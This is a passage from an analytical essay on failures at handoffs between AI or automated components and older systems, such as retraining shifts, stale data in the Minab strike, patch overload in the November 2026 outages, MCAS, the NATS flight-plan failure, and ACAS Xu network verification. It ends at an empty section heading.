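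### Retraining and the receivers nobody listed

Developers retrain models to keep up with such changes, and a better model can break a threshold that worked with the old one. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem from experience at Google. A model's predictions often end up in files or logs, where other teams find them and build systems on them, which the paper calls "undeclared consumers". The model's developers do not know that these systems exist, so nobody warns those teams of an update or checks how it affects their systems.

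Correcting a model's calibration can make an older system miss cases it used to catch. Suppose a model has always reported twice the true risk, and the older system's operators have learned by trial and error to set it to act at a score of 4 percent, where the true risk is 2 percent. If the developers fix the calibration and the threshold stays at 4 percent, the older system will miss every case with a true risk between 2 and 4 percent.

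The developers' own tests may not reveal a shift in scores. AUC, a standard benchmark metric, is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUC unchanged but can push any number of harmless cases over a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that after one language-model update, a filter set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts flagged 15 percent, while AUC changed by less than 0.006.

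Some suppliers present silent replacement as a convenience. *zScore-N* (2026) describes a neural network that replaced a formula for rating cryptocurrency wallets. The interface and the range of scores stayed the same, and the paper says partners need not know which mechanism produced a score. The developers compare the distribution of scores with that of the previous release, and found that networks trained from different starting points agree closely. These checks are sensible, but individual wallets can cross a partner's cutoff even when the overall distribution stays the same.

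An update can also harm one group of cases while improving the average. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update by adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission, using records of 78,475 emergency visits. The 20 percent of visits with the highest predicted risk formed an alert list. The new model caught more of the admitted patients overall, but it caught only 4.2 percent of those who had no lab results yet, versus 18.8 percent for a model retrained on the old inputs. Data from a second hospital gave nearly the same result.

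The patients without lab results had lost their places to patients whose results now gave them higher scores. This happened even though measured calibration had improved, so better calibration does not prevent the problem when the receiving system ranks cases against each other. Using separate thresholds for patients with and without lab results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no drawback. An older alert list built around a single score would need a second input to apply separate thresholds.

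Research on compatible updates tries to prevent such losses during training. Siddappa and colleagues trace the idea to Bansal and colleagues, who asked whether an updated model still fits what its users have learned to expect. Ötleş and colleagues later defined a compatibility measure for medical risk scores, which is the fraction of patient pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. They could raise this fraction with little loss of AUC. The measure only partly protects a receiver with a fixed threshold, because a new model could keep every pair in order, score 1, and still shift all its scores across the threshold.

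Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, keeps the scale fixed instead. After each retraining, the developers run the new model on a large sample of harmless cases and convert its raw scores so that each published score stands for the same false-alarm rate as before. A score of 0.3 means that 1 percent of harmless cases score at least that high, and 0.5 means that 0.1 percent do. Any system that reads the published score can keep its threshold, even if nobody has listed that system as a receiver. In a test on card payments, the measured false-alarm rate was 0.1005 percent, against a target of 0.1 percent.

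The method needs about 64,000 harmless examples to estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent to within a quarter of its value. It also doesn't keep the detection rate fixed or account for base rates. The document depot's gate would have the false-alarm rate its designers chose, but 99 percent of its alarms would still be false.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes a compatibility test for language models that grade other models' work. Before switching versions, the operator scores a stored set of examples with both the old and new versions. The operator then checks separately whether the new scores have bunched together and whether the ranking has changed, because these faults need different repairs. The operator of an older system could run a similar test if the supplier announces the update in advance.

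### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. In its simplest form, engineers take $n$ labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For each one they compute an error score, $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. They sort the error scores and take the $k$-th smallest as a cutoff $q$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up and $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. For a new input, the output set $C(X)$ contains every label whose error score would be at most $q$. The true label $Y$ then satisfies

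$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 999 examples and a tolerated error rate of 10 percent, $q$ is the 900th smallest error score. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a poor model produces large sets. For a numerical forecast, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, a similar procedure gives a range, which could help an operator decide how much reserve to hold.

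The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Cloud over a satellite image or a change in base rate breaks this assumption. Retraining also breaks it because the stored error scores came from the old model, so engineers must recompute them.

The guarantee also applies to all parcels taken together. If 1 percent of parcels contain batteries, a system could leave "battery" out of the set for every battery parcel and still be right 99 percent of the time. Engineers can avoid this by computing a separate cutoff from battery parcels alone, which limits the share of batteries missed. That limit still holds if batteries become more or less common, as long as the battery parcels look the same as before.

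Few older receivers can accept a set as input. The conveyor gate needs a rule that turns the set into a decision, such as diverting a parcel whenever the set includes "battery". The set includes "battery" exactly when that label's probability is at least $1-q$, so the gate is still comparing a score with a threshold, though the threshold now has a known miss rate. That rate is an average, so the misses can still cluster, as they did in the factory.

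## Timing: stale data, and output that arrives faster than it can be checked

A well-calibrated score can still mislead a receiver if it describes the world as it was an hour or a decade ago. Data is stale when it was once correct but the world has changed by the time the receiver uses it. Stale data is hard to notice at a handoff because an old value looks exactly like a new one.

A second timing fault occurs when output arrives faster than people can check it. Many older procedures include a check by a second analyst or a test team, and their designers had a rough idea of how many items a day those people would see. A learned component can multiply that number until nobody has time to check properly, and the check becomes a formality even if every item is correct.

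### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there never fired because its radar was searching the wrong patch of sky, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The system had no learned component, so the case is a precedent from conventional automation.

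When the Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. It then processed only the radar echoes from the range gate, a window around that point. An object inside the window counted as a confirmed Scud. If the window was in the wrong place, the system could not track the missile and did not engage it.

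The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, but the prediction needed a time in seconds, so the software had to convert the count. In effect, it multiplied by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers were only 24 bits long. GAO's figures match a value of one tenth that breaks off after 23 binary places. That value is too small by

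$$\varepsilon = 0.1-\frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} = \frac{0.8}{2^{23}} \approx 9.54\times 10^{-8}$$

As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, notes, the resulting error grew in proportion to the time on the clock. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its time was off by

$$\Delta t = 3.6\times 10^{6}\times 9.54\times 10^{-8} \approx 0.343\ \text{seconds}$$

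The window shifts by this offset multiplied by the target's speed. GAO gives the shift as 687 metres, which implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed given in the same report, 3,750 mph, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either figure implies that the offset affected only one of the two times used in the prediction, because the same offset in both would have cancelled out.

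| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system loses its target once the window has shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had measured a 20 percent shift after eight hours. At that rate, the shift reaches 50 percent after about 20 hours, a limit the Dhahran battery had passed more than three days earlier.

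The design relied on a hidden assumption about how long the system would run. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 mph and to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the Army set it up in permanent positions against missiles more than twice as fast. The same clock error would have mattered less against an aircraft at 1,500 mph, because it would have moved the window less than half as far.

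The Army had the Israeli measurements two weeks before the attack. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more, and they did not work out when the error would become disabling. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they sent a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a warning with a specific limit in hours would probably have been enough.

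### How old is too old

A third of a second was too much at Dhahran because the target was moving fast. For anything that moves, the error from old data is roughly its speed multiplied by the age of the data, so an engineer can divide the largest tolerable error by the speed to estimate how old the data can be. Identification signals in air defence can go stale within minutes for the same reason.

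A fact such as what a building is used for has no speed, only some chance each year of having changed. Suppose one site in 100 changes its use every year. On a list that nobody has updated for seven years, the share of wrong entries is

$$1-0.99^{7}\approx 6.8\%$$

or about 68 entries in a list of 1,000. Someone who uses ten entries a week can look at each site again first, and the old list does little harm. Someone who uses all 1,000 in a day probably cannot, and acts on most of the 68 errors.

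Software that combines several sources can also hide the age of its data. A program that combines this morning's drone video with a database entry from 2013 produces a recommendation with today's date. That date shows when the program ran, but the receiver needs the age of the oldest fact the recommendation depends on.

### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that counted at least 123 children among the dead.

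The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and two sources confirmed this to The Washington Post (2026). President Trump has suggested that Iran could be to blame. The Pentagon has not published its full review. The account below relies on journalists' reports, which draw mostly on unnamed officials, and some of it is second-hand. Minab is an unresolved case because AI's role is still disputed.

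#### The note and the database

The school building in Minab, Iran, had once belonged to the military base next door. By 2016 a wall separated the two and the building had a new use, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields, but the US target data still described the site as a naval facility.

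An intelligence analyst noted the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times.

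The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

Harici, a Turkish news site, adds that both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information needed updating before use. If so, the system displayed a warning about stale data, and the procedure let people continue without acting on it.

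The age of the imagery may matter less than the headlines suggest. The Decoder reports that it was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. The wall had stood for about three years by then, so the pictures may have been recent enough to show a separate site. In that case, the outdated database description, which identified what the pictures showed, did more damage than the old imagery. The published accounts do not settle this.

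The military's procedure for catching such mistakes, called target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

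#### What Maven did

The campaign used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines data from many sources and supports decisions about targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

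Accounts differ on what it did in this case:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.
- heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, and points to outdated data and the chain of steps that led to the attack.
- David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.
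- The AI Incident Database, in its entry AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, words the claim cautiously and describes the targeting system as "reportedly implicated".

These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have recommended the site because the database listed it as a naval facility, and a commander could then have approved the recommendation. In that version there were two handoffs. In the first, Maven received stale data from an older system, and it might have reasoned flawlessly from that data. In the second, it passed its output to a human procedure whose accuracy check was optional.

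The officials who described the Pentagon's review to Bloomberg named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan, whose newsletter openly opposes the Trump administration, overstates this finding in a headline that has the Pentagon blaming AI. Erfan also writes that the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians and that the military relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours.

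The shortage of people began before those cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the project that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

If rechecking one site takes an hour, which is a guess, then verifying 1,000 sites takes 125 analysts a full eight-hour day. That workload does not excuse anyone, because the United States and Israel chose when the war began and could have spread the checks over the preceding weeks. But a command that lets software suggest targets by the thousand must also plan how many people will check them.

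#### What changed afterwards

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, even though the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. Some targeting experts would go further and have software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps, then send any mismatch to a person.

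A comparison of that kind might well have identified the school, because a public map does not depend on the military's database. An AI check that read only the official entry would have confirmed that the site was a naval facility and made everyone more confident in the mistake. A person also has to investigate each mismatch, and the people who could do so were already scarce.

### The outages of November 2026

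The second timing fault became national news in the United States in mid-November 2026, when a series of computer failures hit Microsoft's email, several banks, Apple's services and the air-traffic system. On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts. The next day, NSANet, the internal network on which the National Security Agency (NSA) handles classified information, was offline.

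In this case, the AI components are models that search software for security flaws. Their findings go into an older procedure in which staff write or obtain a fix, called a patch, test it and install it on working systems. The complaint is that the models found more flaws than this procedure could handle. Nobody has suggested that the findings were wrong.

The affected organizations' initial statements were much narrower. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, reported that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in one of its own hardware systems and said that other banks had only seen delays in transactions with Chase. The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Neither statement mentions AI, but neither rules out a patch as the trigger, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications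 network down, people familiar say*, tentatively linked the NSA failure to a series of software upgrades.

Other people made the link to AI. Three people familiar with private talks told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI when they spoke to members of Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). A congressional official said the organizations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a similar explanation in public, saying that many organizations were patching outdated systems and that taking them down and bringing them back up leads to such failures (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National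 Security Agency goes down*).

The best evidence on the recent bank failures is probably a statement by Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America. On 24 November, Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that Moynihan attributed them to real-time patching in response to AI. Moynihan knows the industry from the inside and was speaking on the record, but a bank also has reasons to prefer this explanation to carelessness.

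Some official statements were less helpful. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters that the trouble came from putting "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems". *The Trump White House is starting to admit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News that "super intelligence" was behind the failures. Viewers could easily have thought he meant that an AI had attacked the banks, which no one with knowledge of the events has claimed.

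Administration officials also said that the outages were not connected. This is consistent with the patching explanation, because organizations rushing upgrades in the same week can each break something different. None of these accounts names a specific patch or the flaw it was meant to fix, so the case remains unresolved.

### Why checks fail near full load

A simple model from queueing theory explains why a testing procedure can cope for years and then fail quite suddenly. Suppose patches reach a bank's test team at random, on average $\lambda$ a day. The team tests them one at a time and can manage $\mu$ a day on average, though some take much longer than others. If the testing times follow an exponential distribution, the usual textbook choice, the average time between a patch's arrival and the end of its test is

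$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

The wait depends on the spare capacity, $\mu-\lambda$. The share of patches still untested after $t$ days is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$. For a team that can test ten patches a day, the figures are:

| Patches arriving per day | Load | Average time until tested | Still untested after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 0.7% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 37% |
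| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 61% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 90% |

Going from five patches a day to nine makes the average wait five times as long, and adding less than one more patch a day multiplies that wait by ten. Waits grow this quickly because testers cannot save idle hours for busier days. If they run out of work on Tuesday and fifteen patches arrive on Wednesday, a team at 99 percent load has almost no spare capacity to clear the backlog before the next busy day.

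Above full load, the wait keeps growing instead of settling at an average. If 12 patches a day reach this team, the backlog grows by two every day until someone intervenes. The team can then leave known flaws open for longer or install some patches without testing them. Skipping tests is tempting because it shortens the queue immediately. At 12 patches a day, the team would have to skip at least one test in six to keep the backlog from growing.

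The real numbers have changed far more than that. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. If a test team was busy half the time in 2025 and its work grew in proportion, it would now have about four times as much work as it could handle. At least three-quarters of the fixes would have to wait or be installed untested.

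This somewhat overstates the problem, because Microsoft bundles its fixes and a team can test the bundle as a whole. But the changes in a bundle all arrive together, so when one of 1,400 breaks an old payment system, someone has to find out which one caused the failure.

Organizations can add capacity, and near full load even a small increase shortens the wait. If the team in the example receives 9.5 patches a day, raising its capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average wait from two days to 16 hours. Bank of America put 1,000 contractors and 3,000 employees to work on flaws that AI models had found, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026). An outsider cannot tell which row of the table, if any, describes that team without knowing how many patches it receives.

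### A failure of implementation or a necessary phase

People in security disagree about what the outages mean. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called them "a failure of implementation" in an interview with Forlini (*'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). He argues that a model can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects.

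Conventional patching relied on someone who knew the old system well enough to ask which other programs used the faulty part. When a person found the flaw, that knowledge was often handed over with the finding. An AI-generated finding may be just as accurate but lack it, and no specification required it because nobody had needed to write it down.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance rejects the word "failure". He told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the flaws once they are known. He expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as organizations repair the underlying problems. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

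Steinhauer and Shah can both be right, because the risk of an outage depends on both the number of fixes and the chance that each one causes an outage. If one fix in 1,000 causes an outage, independently of the others, the probability of at least one outage is about 16 percent with 170 fixes and about 75 percent with 1,400. The risk rises even though nobody has become more careless, so Steinhauer has a point that some increase in outages comes with the volume. But the rate of one in 1,000 can also change. Rushed testing raises it, and Shah's remedy, telling the approver which systems a patch affects, would lower it.

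Steinhauer's forecast of a peak is plausible for a fixed body of software, because it contains a finite number of flaws. The forecast is less certain for organizations that keep adding code, and better models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. A bank that plans its testing around an early peak is also assuming that the volume of its input will soon fall.

The bridge comparison also omits that a highway department usually closes one bridge at a time and announces it beforehand. A bank could treat patches similarly by accepting only as many as it can test, starting with those for the most damaging flaws, and restricting access to vulnerable systems until they can be patched. That would keep the test team out of the bottom rows of the table. But the bank would knowingly leave some flaws open while attackers search for them with similar tools.

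## Aviation: from collision-avoidance tables to traffic planning

Aviation investigators usually publish enough detail to follow a bad value from one piece of equipment to the next. Two of the clearest examples are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the August 2023 failure of the UK's flight-plan system. Both are precedents from conventional automation, with no learned component.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

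The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to lift the nose when it is already high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grew too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

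On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the vane on the left of the nose that measures angle of attack read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The vane on the right was working, but MCAS used only one vane on each flight, and on this flight it used the left. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down by tilting the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again because the reading was still high. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

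In March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack vane on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off. No airliner can fly at an angle close to that, but MCAS had no check for impossible values. The plane crashed, killing 157 people.

MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack reading being correct. Boeing accepted this because it assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement within seconds and switch off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser. A false reading made this much harder, because it also went to the stall warning and to the airspeed and altitude displays, so the captain's control column shook and several warnings appeared at once. The NTSB pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without producing those other warnings. Before the first crash, Boeing had also not told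 pilots that MCAS existed.

The assumption about pilots was sometimes right. A day earlier, a different crew had the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft, switched off the motor at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But a safety case can't rest on an assumption that holds only sometimes. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both vanes, ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and acts only once each time the angle rises. The military tanker whose good record Boeing had cited to regulators already compared two sensors.

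### A valid flight plan that stopped two systems

On 28 August 2023, a French airline's flight from Los Angeles to Paris was due to cross the UK. Its flight plan met the international rules. The route included two navigation points with the code DVL, one at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other about 4,000 nautical miles away at Deauville in northern France. Codes can repeat if the points are far apart.

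NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, had software that extracted the UK portion of each incoming flight plan and passed it to an older system that supplies controllers with flight data. Each plan arrived in two versions, the route as the airline had filed it and a fuller list of every point along the way. The software found where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace in the fuller list, then looked for those points in the filed route. The exit point was not in the filed route, so the software used the next point that was, Deauville. It searched the route for Deauville's code, "DVL", but found Devil's Lake, which had the same code and came before the UK entry point. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from the UK before its entry.

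The software had no rule for such a plan, so it shut down, as designed, to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down too. Both were out of action within 20 seconds.

A backup of this kind protects against a broken disk or power supply, but not against an input that the shared software cannot handle, because both copies contain the same hidden assumption, here that a code appears only once in a flight plan. The software had processed about 15 million plans before the assumption caused a failure.

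NATS also had a backup store of flight data that lasted four hours. Engineers took longer than that to find the cause, so staff had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Shutting down was a defensible response to data that might mislead a controller, but the software shut down the whole system when only one plan was in doubt. Setting that plan aside for a person to examine would have delayed one flight.

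### Squeezing a table into an old computer

The best-studied attempt to replace an older aviation component with a learned one is in collision avoidance. Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is the ACAS X family, and the version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns.

The designers of ACAS Xu worked out its decisions in advance. Each state in its table describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each state, the designers used dynamic programming to score five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In flight, the software finds the nearest state in the table and picks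 the advisory with the highest score.

The collision-avoidance table is too big for the computers on board aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version cut down by a factor of 180 has 120 million states and 600 million scores. Newer hardware could hold it, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so they trained neural networks to approximate the table.

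| Representation of the turn advisories | Size |
|---|---|
| Original table | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| Reduced table | Over 2 GB |
| Size that would suit older avionics | Under 120 MB |
| Neural networks | 2.4 MB |

The saving is easy to check for the networks that researchers now use as a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in six layers. With 50 neurons in each layer, the number of stored values is

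$$45\times\bigl[(5\cdot 50+50)+5\,(50\cdot 50+50)+(50\cdot 5+5)\bigr]=598{,}725$$

At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 MB. About 600,000 numbers stand in for 600 million.

Onboard memory has grown since 2018, but not enough to run the reduced table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a current flight-management computer with 512 MB of memory, while the table needs at least 4 GB.

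### Why the scores matter as well as the advice

It might seem enough for a network to learn the best advisory for each state. The software that receives its output needs more than that, because sensors are imprecise and the other aircraft could be in any of several places. ACAS Xu therefore considers a set of possible states $s_i$, gives each a weight $b_i$, and chooses the advisory $a$ with the highest weighted score:

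$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_i b_i\,Q(s_i,a)$$

Suppose the other aircraft has a 60 percent chance of being in one place, where a left turn scores 10 and a right turn scores 9. It has a 40 percent chance of being in another, where left scores 2 and right scores 8. Weighted by probability, left scores 6.8 and right scores 8.6, so the system should advise a right turn. A network that reported only the best advisory for each place, and not the scores, would favour left by 60 to 40.

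Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network on the scores, but changed the penalty for errors. Ordinary training penalises every error in a score by its square, but the best two scores in a state are often close, so a tiny error can swap them and change the advice. The researchers increased the penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. The network preserved the table's turn advisories in 90 to 94 percent of states with the new penalty, compared with 72 to 74 percent with ordinary training.

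Another error can come from the scoring convention, because the best advisory has the highest score in the 2018 paper but the lowest in the competition's networks. A receiver built for one convention and connected to a network that uses the other would choose the worst advisory every time, and the five scores would look normal.

### What the proofs cover

Testing cannot cover every possible encounter. In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can sometimes prove that a neural network will not give a particular kind of bad advice for any input in a given region.

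Reluplex exploits the simplicity of the neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Given which neurons output zero, the network is a set of linear equations, and a solver can determine whether any input in the region leads to the bad advice. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a problem into cases only when it has to.

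One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearly straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original work, some checks took days and some never finished. Reluplex also found counterexamples on many of the networks, in which "clear of conflict" came out as the worst option even though the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The 2026 competition still uses these 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds each so that all of them fit into six hours.

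Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a test score, but it covers only one property in one region of the input space and doesn't check whether the inputs are accurate. If a faulty sensor reports that a nearby aircraft is far away, the network can satisfy all ten properties and still advise the pilot to stay on course. MCAS similarly worked as designed but acted on a false angle-of-attack reading.

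Later work proved, for simplified versions of the system, that an aircraft following the network's advice would avoid a collision. In the version for turns, both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of several methods for such proofs, which concluded that no existing tool both gives complete answers and scales to large problems. None of this work established that a network gives the same advice as the table in every situation.

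### Where the network and the table differ

Even with the improved training, Julian and colleagues' network gave different advice in 6 to 10 percent of the states where the table called for a turn. An average over all states can hide these disagreements, because the right advice in many of them is "clear of conflict". Disagreements are most likely near the boundaries between advisories, where the top two scores are close.

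The runner-up in such a state scores almost as well in the table as the best advisory. But near a boundary between left and right, the runner-up is a turn in the opposite direction. If the advice kept changing, the aircraft could lose the time it needed to get clear, as the Uber car in Tempe did when its labels kept changing. The table includes the previous advisory partly to prevent this, and the networks also take it into account.

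The network may also be better than the table. In simulations of millions of encounters, Julian and colleagues found that it improved most measures of safety and efficiency and made one operational measure slightly worse. They attribute this to smoothing, since the network's output changes gradually between neighbouring states where the table's jumps abruptly. This suggests that the network is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the table.

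For certification, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center treat the collision-avoidance table as the specification and any departure from it as an error to remove. They add a "safety net", a small table of every state in which the neural network gives the wrong advice. The software checks this table first and uses the stored advisory if the current state is listed. Otherwise, it uses the network. Unlike systems that switch to a trusted controller when something looks wrong, this approach requires engineers to find all the exceptions before the aircraft flies.

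Many network designs were tested on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The best had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons and matched at least 97 percent of the table. Even with the stored exceptions included, the turn system shrank by a factor of almost 1,000 and the climb system by a factor of more than 10. A less accurate network needs a longer list of exceptions but is no less safe.

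The guarantee holds at the table's grid points. Real encounters fall between these points, so the guarantee covers them only if the software first rounds each input to the nearest point, as the table does. An earlier version of the method covered whole regions between points, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds that had already lost their vertical separation. The full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones, so checking them completely would take much more work.

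The two groups' results point to a tradeoff in using a safety net. It makes the software easy to defend to a regulator because the output matches the table at every grid point, but it also removes any improvement the network had made at those points. That seems reasonable for a system whose behavior must be predictable to certifiers. Few learned components can use such a safety net, because tasks like interpreting camera images have no complete table of correct answers.

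### SMART and its chain of receivers

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is a planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in the Washington area on 21 September 2026 and extended nationwide on 10 November. The start-up Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a "planning layer" that uses AI to predict congestion and suggest routes and departure times, mostly before flights leave. The tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and the number of controllers on duty. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

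SMART's advice reaches controllers indirectly. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), specialists at a single site near Washington study the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers around the country for consideration. People at each step can catch mistakes, but they may also assume that someone earlier has already checked, particularly if the recommendation arrives without the data behind it.

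It is unclear how much of SMART relies on machine learning. The FAA calls it AI, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Members of Congress have asked which models it uses.

#### The trial figures

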